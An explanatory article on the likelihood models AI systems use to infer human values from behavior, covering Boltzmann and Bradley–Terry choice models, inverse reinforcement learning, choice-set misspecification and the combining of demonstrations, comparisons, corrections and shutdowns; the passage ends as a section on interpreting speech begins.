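# Choosing the likelihood model that links human behavior to the values an AI infers

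## What a likelihood model does and why the choice matters

A likelihood model is an assumed rule that gives the probability of each thing a person might do, for each set of values that person might hold. An AI system that learns what people want needs such a rule because it can't observe values directly, only behavior such as a route driven, a sentence typed, or a click on the better of two answers. The likelihood model determines which values each act is evidence for. Papers also call it a human model, a behavioral model or a preference model.

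Engineers already use such models at large scale. In 2024 Barnes and colleagues fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the routes it recommended improved on the earlier ones by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, knew of no larger published application that learns from what people do. With chat assistants, the evidence is more often a judgment, in which a person reads two answers and picks one. Developers then use the values inferred from many such picks to guide the assistant's training.

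### Rewards, policies and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces this vocabulary with the example of a thermostat meant to keep a room at 70°F, and the same example can illustrate all the terms here.

A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes or steps, and researchers use it to represent what a person values. The thermostat's reward function gives 1 point whenever the room is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *trajectory* is a sequence of situations and actions, such as a record of one evening's temperatures and when the heater was on. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. "On below 70, off otherwise" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin every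 minute to decide whether the heater runs. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, so if the reward function scores the room once a minute, an evening with 200 minutes within that range has a return of 200.

Later rewards often count for less. The *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 usually written γ, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9 per hour, comfort an hour from now counts 0.9 times as much as comfort now, and comfort two hours from now counts 0.81 times as much.

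The *value of a state* is the expected return from that state onward. A room at 65°F and a room at 50°F both give no reward now, but the warmer one has the higher value because it is closer to comfort. The *value of an action*, written Q, is the expected return from taking that action and choosing well afterward. At 65°F, neither switching the heater on nor leaving it off gives any reward in the next few seconds, but switching it on has the higher Q. This matters for inference because people do many things for their later effects. An observer who counted only the reward in the next ten seconds would see somebody cross a cold room to the heater and wrongly infer that the person enjoys walking.

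### Bayes' rule for rewards

Write R for a candidate reward function and D for the behavior on record. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

P(R), the prior, is how plausible the candidate was before anyone looked at the behavior. The likelihood model supplies P(D | R), the probability of this behavior if R were what the person valued. P(R | D), the posterior, is how plausible the candidate is afterwards. P(D) is the same for every candidate and only scales the results so that they add up to 1. The ratio of two candidates' posteriors is therefore the ratio of their priors multiplied by the ratio of their likelihoods.

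When D contains several choices, the usual method is to treat them as independent once R is fixed and multiply their probabilities. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this. The full probability of a trajectory also depends on how the world responds to each action, but the paper notes that these factors appear in both the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule and cancel, leaving the assumption about how the person chooses.

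*Maximum likelihood* takes less computation than finding the full posterior, and the difference is large when R is a neural network with billions of parameters. It leaves out the prior and returns the single R that makes the recorded behavior most probable, usually by minimizing −log P(D | R). If the prior is flat, this R is also the peak of the posterior. A single R doesn't show how many other reward functions would have fitted the behavior nearly as well. Both methods require choosing the form of P(D | R) before inferring anything from the data.

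### The Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry formulas

The form most researchers choose is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward:

P(a) = exp(β × r(a)) / Σ exp(β × r(b))

The sum runs over every option b that the person could have taken, including a. For a step inside a longer task, the action value Q replaces r. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the best option gets nearly all the probability. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes β as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose the optimal action.

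With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

At β = 1, two options with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the option with the higher reward has a probability of 73%, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Predictions depend only on the difference, so adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing, and the scale has no natural zero. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

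Developers of language models use this formula to train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score. In the procedure Lambert describes, the network scores both answers in a pair, and the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the answer the person picked. If the network scored the picked answer 2 points higher than the other, the penalty is 0.13. If it scored the picked answer 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13, and training raises that answer's score relative to the other's.

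Statisticians have long known this procedure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies it as logistic regression on reward differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies it as the binary logit that economists use, applied to choices between trajectory segments or answers instead of goods.

### Where the formula came from

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) credits the psychologists Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959) with the important early models of probabilistic choice. Thurstone modeled comparisons between pairs of things, such as which of two weights feels heavier. Luce assumed that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. In this psychological tradition, the randomness is in the person, who may answer differently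 when offered the same choice twice.

In the economist McFadden's 1974 paper, each person takes the option with the highest utility, and choices look random only because the analyst can't observe part of that utility. If the unobserved parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the exponential form above. The same formula therefore has two justifications, which differ on whether a surprising choice is a slip or reflects a taste that nobody recorded. In 1987 Rust extended McFadden's approach to sequences of choices, replacing immediate reward with Q.

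In computer science, Ng and Russell (2000) asked in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* how to recover a reward function from behavior that is optimal for it. Many reward functions fit any one policy, and a reward of zero everywhere fits every policy, so they preferred rewards that most sharply distinguish the observed policy from the alternatives. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir took a Bayesian approach, keeping a probability distribution over candidate reward functions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes their main result, that a system minimizes its expected loss by acting on the average of that distribution.

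People can recognize plenty of behavior that they cannot demonstrate, so in 2017 Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behavior for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. Their likelihood model applied Bradley–Terry to the summed reward of each clip, modified to assume that 10% of the answers were random.

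Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI named it as the training method when it announced ChatGPT. The method no longer dominates training as it did then. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes it as one component alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Preference data now mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify and that no program can check. Developers are also least likely to notice errors in the inferred values when those values concern such qualities.

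Few people in the field believe the formula literally. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who was then joining Google DeepMind to direct its safety and alignment work, said in her talk *Optimized Misalignment* that people are not noisily rational and that the model is "completely wrong" but can be useful anyway.

### Ten lunches and two answers

A small example shows how much the choice of likelihood model can affect what an AI infers. A person eats lunch at the same canteen for ten days, choosing cake on six days and salad on four. An assistant is trying to infer which the person values more. It considers only two hypotheses, that cake is worth 1 more than salad or that cake is worth 1 less, and considers them equally likely before seeing any lunches.

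Under the Boltzmann model at β = 1, if cake is worth 1 more than salad, the chance of cake on any day is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73.1%, and the chance of salad is 26.9%. If cake is worth 1 less, the two numbers swap. The probability of the whole record, six cake days and four salad days, is 0.731⁶ × 0.269⁴ = 0.00080 under the first hypothesis and 0.00011 under the second. These are the probabilities of the ten days in one particular order, but counting the other orders would multiply both by the same number, so the ratio is 7.4 to 1 either way. Since the priors were equal, the posterior for "values cake more" is 7.4 / 8.4, or 88%.

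Now suppose that seeing the cake at the counter adds a momentary temptation of 1.5, which affects the choice but isn't part of what the person values. If cake is worth 1 more than salad, the total pull toward it is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the chance of cake is 92.4%. If cake is worth 1 less, the pull is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the chance of cake is still 62.2%. The same multiplication gives 0.000021 for the first hypothesis and 0.00118 for the second. The ratio is now 57 to 1 the other way, and the posterior for "values salad more" is 98%.

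| | Cake worth 1 more | Cake worth 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann: chance of cake each day | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Boltzmann: probability of the ten days | 0.00080 | 0.00011 |
| Boltzmann: posterior | **88%** | 12% |
| With temptation: chance of cake each day | 92.4% | 62.2% |
| With temptation: probability of the ten days | 0.000021 | 0.00118 |
| With temptation: posterior | 2% | **98%** |

The answer flips because the two models weigh each day's choice differently. In the plain Boltzmann model, each cake day multiplies the odds that the person prefers cake by 2.7, and each salad day divides them by 2.7, so six cake days and four salad days leave cake ahead by two days' worth of evidence. In the model with temptation, a cake day multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because a person who prefers salad would often take cake too. A salad day means that the person resisted temptation, and it divides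 the odds by 5, so the four salad days outweigh the six cake days.

Both calculations use the same record and prior, and the arithmetic in both is correct. An assistant ordering tomorrow's lunch will order cake in one case and salad in the other, and be fairly confident either way.

### Predicting behavior and inferring values

The lunches give little reason to expect that the model that predicts better will also infer the right values. Averaged over the two hypotheses, the temptation model gives the ten days a probability of 0.00060 and the plain Boltzmann model 0.00045, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence. If the difference in worth can take any size, maximum likelihood puts cake 0.41 above salad in the plain model and 1.09 below it in the temptation model. Both fitted models predict cake on exactly 60% of days, so no number of lunches at the same counter could distinguish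 them.

The two models make different predictions when the situation changes. If the person orders the evening before, with no cake in sight, the plain model still predicts cake 60% of the time, while the temptation model predicts 25%. An AI system constantly acts in new situations, and often creates them, so the error from choosing the wrong model doesn't show up in the developer's data but appears later, when the system is in use.

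McFadden met a milder version of this in practice. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened in San Francisco, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. His team surveyed travelers, fitted a logit model and forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. In Access Magazine, McFadden later wrote that the team was "right for the wrong reasons", at least in part. The model overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. The forecast was accurate even though the model was partly wrong about the travelers, and a planner who used the same model to decide whether stations needed parking would have been misled.

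The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe a starker case. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that has the right goal but makes small mistakes about how the work leads to it may well score lower, and a procedure that selects for predictive accuracy will then discard it. The model that remains would wrongly predict that the person would decline a shortcut to the goal.

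They also ran the calculation for a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the end. One likelihood model treated her as optimal apart from Boltzmann noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. A second model, which allowed that she might give extra weight to the present moment, never did. When Alice finally did the work, the first model's estimate returned to about where it had started, because it could explain the whole sequence only as a great deal of noise.

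Steinhardt and Evans grant that it is reasonable to expect a model with the right goal to predict better in the end, because real behavior is richer than these toy cases. Studying, for example, differs in many small details from reading for fun, and a model with the right goal should pick those details up. Steinhardt and Evans respond with an analogy from language modeling, where for years models that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than models with the structure built in. The analogy is only suggestive, but it shows that a truer account of the mechanism can predict less accurately for a long time.

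The same gap exists in the training of chat assistants. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons not used in training, its calibration and the behavior that results from using it, and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. Accuracy and calibration are tests of prediction. A reward model can pass both and still have learned, for instance, that people value confident answers, when the raters merely found them hard to fault.

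Testing in more situations helps with the canteen, and perhaps with the 99 days, but it doesn't always help. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior well across many real and hypothetical circumstances. Still, what most people know about addiction would make them hesitate to have an assistant offer him cigarettes. That knowledge has to enter through the likelihood model, since Bob's choices don't contain it. Some authors have proposed giving special weight to choices that people make after long reflection, with expert advice or a trial period, on the premise that such choices are closer to what a person really values. Steinhardt and Evans consider turning that idea into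 a practical and safe algorithm an open problem.

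## Reading demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and shutdowns as choices

The assistant knew that the person in the canteen was choosing between cake and salad, but most behavior doesn't come with a list of options. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, or switches the robot off, reveals something about what they value. To use that act as evidence, an AI has to assume what else the person could have done, and it needs a way to assign a reward to a push. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed a general way to do both in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, and papers from 2025 and 2026 that mix several kinds of evidence still build on it.

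### Choice set, grounding and probability

The *choice set*, C, contains the options the person is supposed to have chosen from. Sometimes the options are on a screen, but often the AI has to imagine them. The *grounding*, written ψ, translates each option into a trajectory, because a reward function can only score trajectories. A push has no reward of its own, but the path that the arm follows after the push does. The Boltzmann formula then applies to the translated options:

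P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option fits many trajectories, as the instruction "avoid the rug" does, the formula uses their average reward.

As β grows without limit, the formula becomes a set of constraints that rule out any reward function scoring another option in C above the chosen one. People choose less reliably than this, but the constraints make it easy to see the most an AI could learn from a given kind of evidence.

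Jeon and colleagues also give a justification for the exponential form that doesn't rely on slips or unrecorded tastes. Suppose a person settles for options that are, on average, some fixed amount worse than the best one. Of the many probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about which mistakes the person makes. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a lower β. The argument is reasonable for an observer who knows nothing else about the person's mistakes, but it doesn't apply to one who knows about the temptation at the canteen counter.

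| Evidence | Choice set | Grounding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | Each stands for itself | Anything on which the two trajectories agree |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Each stands for itself | How inferior trajectories rank against each other |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent by the push | Anything no push could change, such as where the path ends |
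| Shutdown | Switching off, or doing nothing | Stopping in place, or carrying on | Anything before the stop or away from the robot's path |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The histories that lead to that state | Whatever the person had no occasion to disturb |

### Comparisons, corrections and shutdowns

For comparisons, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Jeon and colleagues illustrate what an answer rules out using a robot that crosses a grid to reach a goal, with a rug in the way. If both paths reach the goal and only one crosses the rug, a fully reliable vote for the path around it eliminates every reward function that favors walking on the rug. The vote gives no information about the goal, because both paths end there. Comparisons have a large advantage over everything else in the table because the developer draws up the choice set and therefore knows what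 it is.

With a physical correction, the robot is already moving along a planned path when the person pushes it. The grounding bends the plan like a springy wire. The point that the person pushed moves to its new position, the two ends stay fixed, and the points between shift smoothly. The probability of a push is then

P(push) = exp(β × r(path bent by this push)) / Σ exp(β × r(path bent by another push))

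where the sum covers every push the person could have given, including this one. A fully reliable push rules out any reward function under which a different push would have produced a better path.

Another common, simpler reading treats a correction as a comparison between the robot's original path and the corrected one, as in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The robot can learn different things under the two readings. Suppose someone pushes the arm 10 cm away from a laptop. If the choice set holds every possible push, the person has also turned down 5 cm and 20 cm, so 10 cm must be about right. If it holds only the two paths, the robot learns only that 10 cm is better than none, and 20 cm might be better still. The two-path reading is safer when people push in a hurry and don't aim carefully.

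For a shutdown, the human's options are to press the switch or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the robot's trajectory so far, followed by the robot staying still until the time runs out. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was going to follow.

P(off) = exp(β × r(stopped)) / (exp(β × r(stopped)) + exp(β × r(continued)))

The two trajectories are the same until the stop, so the rewards before it cancel and only the rewards after it matter. If the rest of the plan is worth 3 less than standing still, then at β = 1 the person presses the switch with probability 95%. If it is worth 1 more, the probability is 27%. One press therefore multiplies the odds that the plan was bad rather than good by 3.5.

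The same formula makes doing nothing informative. The person leaves the robot running 5% of the time under the bad plan and 73% of the time under the good one, so an untouched switch favors the good plan by a factor of about 15. This holds only if the person was watching and could reach the switch. If they had left the room, the choice set contained only one option, so the untouched switch is not evidence for either plan. A robot that ignored this difference would keep growing more confident in its plans while nobody was watching.

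### What a tidy room shows

People also leave evidence behind without addressing the robot. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that a room where people have been living is already arranged largely as they want it. An unbroken vase in the middle of the floor suggests that somebody has been walking around it. The probability of finding the room in state s is the sum over every history h that could have led there:

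P(s | r) = Σ P(h | r)

A reward function becomes less plausible if people who held it would usually have left the room in some other state.

Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, giving the robot an incomplete task and letting it infer the rest from the room. In one room, the robot was told only to reach a door, but it inferred a penalty for broken vases and walked around the vase. In a second room, a toy train ran on a track. A robot using a simpler method, which penalized any change from the initial state, broke the train at once because a broken train stayed where it was. The robot that inferred preferences from histories put no weight on the train's location and left the train alone. In a third test, the robot had no task, but it saw apples in a basket that had been empty earlier and began to harvest apples.

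Two results show the method's limits. In one room, a battery was missing and the train was still running. The method inferred both that the resident wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because the evidence fit the two explanations almost equally well. In another room, the vase stood far from any sensible route between the resident's starting point and her goal. She wouldn't have broken it however she felt about vases, so the intact vase was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. All these tests relied on features that the researchers chose by hand and on known rules for how the room changes. Without those rules, a robot can't tell what people arranged from what would have happened anyway.

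Jeon and colleagues recast this method to fit their formula, treating the room's possible states as the choice set and grounding each state in the average reward of its histories. They note that the result isn't quite equivalent to the original method, and the difference can be large. Suppose state A has one history worth 0 and nine worth −5, while state B has a single history worth 0. At β = 1, summing over histories gives A a probability of 51%, while averaging the rewards first gives it 1%. The sum is more sensible here because someone who ended up in A almost certainly got there through the history worth 0, even though nine worse histories also lead there.

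### Three readings of a demonstration

In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and the choice set is every trajectory they could have performed. Researchers have interpreted demonstrations in three main ways.

The strictest reading assumes the demonstration is optimal, so it rules out every reward function under which another trajectory would have scored higher. In the rug world, a single path rules out reward functions that favor the rug, favor dirtying it, or penalize reaching the goal. But if the demonstrator takes one careless step, this reading also rules out the true reward function.

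The whole-trajectory reading applies the Boltzmann formula to complete trajectories:

P(d) = exp(β × r(d)) / Σ exp(β × r(t))

Here d is the demonstration and the sum runs over every possible trajectory t. A slightly worse route is now slightly less probable instead of impossible. But the formula treats the person as choosing the whole trajectory, including the parts that depend on luck. Consider a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning, where winning is worth 10, losing is worth −1 and not buying is worth 0. Because "buy and win" is by far the best trajectory, the formula predicts at β = 1 that the person buys the ticket 99.5% of the time, even if it weights each trajectory by the odds of its outcome. A learner that saw somebody decline the ticket would conclude that winning is worth much less to them than 10.

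The causal-entropy reading avoids this by modeling one action at a time. With β = 1, as Shah and colleagues use it,

P(a in state s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, b))

The sum covers every action b available in that state. Q averages over the random outcomes that could follow an action, since the person chooses only the action. The ticket has a Q of −0.89, and the formula predicts that the person buys it 29% of the time. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its steps. V also accounts for noise in the person's later choices. Rawat and Rust point out that economists derive the same formula by assuming that people have unobserved tastes, whereas the entropy derivation has people act as if randomness were itself rewarding. They see no clear reason why anyone should value randomness.

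If each action always leads to the same result, as is nearly true of turns on a road network, the causal-entropy formula and the whole-trajectory formula give the same probabilities. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of how researchers infer travel preferences, explains that modeling a route as a series of link choices gives every complete route a probability without requiring a list of routes.

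### Google Maps

The largest comparison of these readings is Barnes and colleagues' study of Google Maps, first released as *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). The demonstrations were trips people drove with navigation on, over a road network of 200 million states. A recommended route counted as correct only if it exactly matched the driven route. Worldwide, the share of correct driving routes rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with the learned reward.

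The researchers also compared methods in nine metropolitan areas, giving each method the same flexible reward model. One method was close to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, in which the driver compares turns by the best route available after each.

| Assumption about drivers | Correct routes, cars | Correct routes, mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|
| They take the best route | 46.8% | 52.2% |
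| At each turn, they weigh the best continuation | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| At each turn, they weigh all continuations | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| They weigh all continuations for some distance, then the best one | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Allowing for noise raised accuracy by about three percentage points. The exact form of the noise hardly mattered, and the two middle rows switch order between cars and two-wheelers. The flexibility of the reward function mattered more. With a simple linear reward, the method that weighs all continuations got 45.2% of car routes right. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the last method did best because drivers consider many routes nearby and approximate farther away. The differences are too small to establish much about how drivers think, and route matching is a test of prediction.

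An example from Nottingham shows how a flexible reward can predict well for the wrong reason. The map marked a road segment as private property because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed and drivers kept using the road. The model, which has a separate reward parameter for every road segment, fitted their behavior by giving the gated segment a large positive reward. The recommended routes improved, but nobody values driving past that gate. The map was wrong about where drivers could go, and the learning procedure treated that error as a preference. Tran and colleagues warn of the opposite case, in which a model lists a route that was unavailable and a flexible reward compensates for the error.

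### When the learner has the wrong choice set

Such an error can grow quickly. For example, a person in an office kitchen takes instant coffee on five days because the espresso machine is broken, but the learner believes the machine works. The learner considers two hypotheses about the person's rewards for espresso, instant coffee and tea: (2, 1, 0) if they love espresso, and (0, 1, 0) if they don't care for it. Each hypothesis starts at 50%, and β is 1.

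The person could choose only between instant coffee and tea. Whether or not the person loves espresso, instant beats tea by 1 and has a probability of 73.1%. The five choices are therefore no evidence about espresso. The learner's formula, however, includes espresso in the sum, so it gives instant coffee a probability of 24.5% if the person loves espresso and 57.6% if not. Each day's choice multiplies the odds that the person does not love espresso by 2.35, and five days multiply them by 72. The learner ends up 98.6% sure that the person does not love espresso.

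More data of the same kind makes this worse, because each morning multiplies the odds again. The learner also sees nothing unexpected. If it had made the opposite mistake and believed that a working machine was broken, the first espresso would have exposed the error.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied such errors systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Their opening example is a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. The formula doesn't distinguish between an option that was unavailable, like the machine in the kitchen, and one that was available but unnoticed, like the cheap peanuts.

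Their experiments used four grid worlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person gave the best demonstration in their real choice set. One robot learned from the demonstration using that set, another learned from it using an incorrect set, and the researchers measured how much reward the second robot lost compared with the first. They classified the errors by whether the person could perform the best trajectory across both sets, and by whether the robot's set left out real options, added unreal ones or did both. Each class contained 24 randomly generated cases.

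| Could the person perform the best trajectory? | Robot's assumed choice set | Mean reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds unreal options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds unreal options | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

A negative number means the error helped. The median loss was zero in every class, because many errors weren't large enough to change what the robot did. The high average in the bottom row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

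Severe errors in inferring a person's values happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes they had. In one case, the person could perform only two poor trajectories and picked the one that touched slightly less lava. The robot assumed that several shorter trajectories with less lava were also available, so it inferred that the person wanted a long trip and plenty of lava, the opposite of the truth.

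Freedman and colleagues also proved that in some conditions these errors cause no loss on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options. If the robot loses by mistaking the first set for the second, it gains as much by mistaking the second for the first, so the average loss is zero when both mistakes are equally likely. This explains why the numbers in the first two rows mirror each other, but it is little reassurance in practice, where one mistake tends to be more common than the other. Machines break and shoppers overlook things, so the person usually has fewer options than an observer would list.

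An experiment in a fifth grid world used a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only trajectories that ended at the goal, since people tend to take "goal" to mean the place where a task ends. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Wrongly including that one trajectory produced a loss of 0.666, about three times the average in the fourth row of the table.

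Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err toward a large choice set, because this makes the worst class of error rarer. In the kitchen, whether including too many options helps or harms depends on the preference the learner is trying to infer. Adding the broken machine to the choice set pushes the learner toward the truth if the person doesn't care for espresso (the second row of the table), but misleads it if the person loves espresso (the fourth row). The effect on confidence can also reverse between settings. In the grid worlds, extra options tended to leave the robot less confident than it should have been, while in the kitchen they make the learner far too confident.

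Alternatively, the learner can treat the choice set as uncertain. If it starts with a 20% probability that the machine was broken all week, then after the same five mornings it assigns a 69% probability, instead of 98.6%, to the person not caring for espresso, and a broken machine becomes more likely than not. Even a starting probability of 5% lowers the figure to 86%. This works only for failures that someone thought to include. Freedman and colleagues propose that a robot could also check its assumed options with the person when a choice looks implausible, which would take one question in this example.

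Nobody has a complete answer for routes. Tran and colleagues note that analysts don't observe which routes a traveler considered, and that generating a list of plausible routes can bias the inferred preferences unless the analyst corrects for how the list was made. Modeling the choice link by link removes the need for a list, but assumes that drivers consider every route the network allows.

### Similar options

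The Boltzmann formula can mispredict choices even when the choice set is right. In the standard example, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and so does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The formula gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so it predicts that the share of trips by car will fall from one half to one third. A more natural prediction is that the car keeps its half and the buses share the rest. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in 1960 against Luce's assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available.

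The same distortion affects a learner that infers values from behavior. If the commuter still drives half the time when there are two buses, the formula can fit this only by making the car worth 0.69 more than either bus, so the learner infers a preference for driving that comes only from the number of buses.

Trajectories make the problem much worse, because almost every one has countless near-copies. If a left turn at a junction leads to one route, a right turn leads to ten nearly identical ones, and all eleven routes are equally good, the whole-trajectory formula predicts that 91% of drivers turn right. A driver who turns left then seems to have a strong reason for it.

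Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each trajectory's weight by the amount of similar company it has:

P(t) ∝ exp(r(t)) / Σ similarity(t, t′)

The sum runs over all trajectories t′, including t itself. Similarity is highest for two trajectories with identical features and decreases smoothly as their features diverge. In the bus example, the similarities sum to 2 for each bus and 1 for the car, so the weights are ½, ½ and 1, and the probability of choosing the car returns to ½.

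An experiment tested the prediction on 77 people recruited online, who chose routes around an obstacle on a grid. When one group was offered one route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A separate group was offered the same two routes plus two more on the right, similar to the first one there. The Boltzmann formula predicted that the left share would fall to 23%, and the similarity formula predicted that it would stay at 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, much closer to the similarity formula's prediction, although only 37 people saw the larger set and the task was very simple.

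In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that each formula inferred rewards better when the simulated people followed it, so the correction helps only to the extent that real people group similar options. They also found that an AI using the plain Boltzmann formula learns too little from a demonstration that has many near-copies and too much from one that has few.

That matters for real robots, which can't enumerate every trajectory and must estimate the sum from a sample. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, and the researchers repeated the inference with different samples. On the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, the similarity formula gave more consistent answers from single demonstrations when the samples held 100 trajectories or fewer, but this advantage disappeared with larger samples. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the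 plain formula was more consistent. They couldn't check either formula's accuracy, because the true reward isn't known for real people.

The correction also requires a new assumption about which features make options similar. Two routes may seem alike because both pass to the right of an obstacle, even if nobody cares which side they pass on. A learner given only the features people value will miss such groupings. Transport researchers face the same difficulty and have developed several corrections for routes that share roads, as Tran and colleagues describe.

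### Combining kinds of evidence

Because a single formula covers all these acts, an AI can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, just as it would with several choices of one kind. Each factor has its own choice set, grounding and, if necessary, β. In 2020, Jeon and colleagues used this to have a simulated robot request whichever kind of evidence would most shrink the set of possible reward functions. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became better later for settling fine distinctions.

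Larian and colleagues (2026) explain much of this pattern. They assumed a perfectly reliable teacher and a reward that is a weighted sum of features. With only five pieces of evidence, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most and shutdowns least, because a demonstration shows that one trajectory is preferred to every alternative, while a comparison shows that it is preferred to only one. With unlimited evidence, comparisons narrowed the rewards most. Optimal demonstrations only show which trajectory is best, but comparisons can also rank two bad trajectories, which matters when a robot in a new place has only bad options. Shutdowns still narrowed the rewards least, since each concerns a single trajectory and the states along it.

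Where evidence comes from also affects how informative each kind is. When Larian and colleagues drew evidence at random in a grid world with lava, shutdowns were more informative than comparisons. People stop a robot just before it enters the lava, but two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained neural reward models on six kinds of simulated evidence in ten environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving. With error-free evidence, several kinds performed comparably, and in three environments some of them matched an expert trained on the true reward. Descriptions of situations generally did best, but the simulated descriptions stated the average true reward of a group of similar situations, which no human annotator could supply.

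The formalism requires summing over every possible trajectory, which is infeasible for a walking robot, so Metz and colleagues instead recorded each demonstration as preferred to random behavior. Strictly, this rules out only reward functions that score random behavior above walking, but in their experiments it worked better than comparing demonstrations with other imperfect attempts. Both this study and Larian and colleagues' used simulated people who chose according to the assumed model or a noisy version of it, so they measure how much an AI would learn from each kind of evidence if the model were right.

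Multiplying probabilities also ignores the person's choice of which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to push it or speak to it, which may mean that its plan was too flawed to correct. Jeon and colleagues suggest modeling this as another Boltzmann choice, made before the feedback itself. The learner then needs to know which kinds of feedback were available, since a person with both hands full could not have pushed the robot.

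Evidence of a second kind also doesn't quickly correct an error in the first. Suppose the learner in the kitchen, now at 72 to 1 against espresso, asks whether the person would rather have espresso or instant coffee. The choice set is now correct, and the person says espresso. At β = 1, that answer divides the odds by 2.7, which still leaves a 96% probability that the person does not care for espresso. The odds would still be slightly against espresso after four such answers, and would favor it only after the fifth.

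## Reading what people say: instructions, stated goals and deliberate teaching

The learner in the office kitchen got closer to the truth only after it asked a question and took the answer, "espresso", at face value. Statements are easy to collect and can cover situations that never come up in behavior. But people choose their words to inform the listener and often also to be kind or to change what the listener does next. A likelihood model for speech has to specify how much each of these goals counts.

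### What a sentence is evidence for

If an AI interprets an instruction such as "avoid the rug" only by the trajectories that fit it, it ignores what the speaker could have said instead. Suppose a host tells a cooking assistant that some of the guests eat meat. This is literally true even if all of them do, but the assistant should still plan a vegetarian dish, because a host whose guests all ate meat would normally have said "all". The choice set for a sentence therefore includes the other sentences the speaker might have used.

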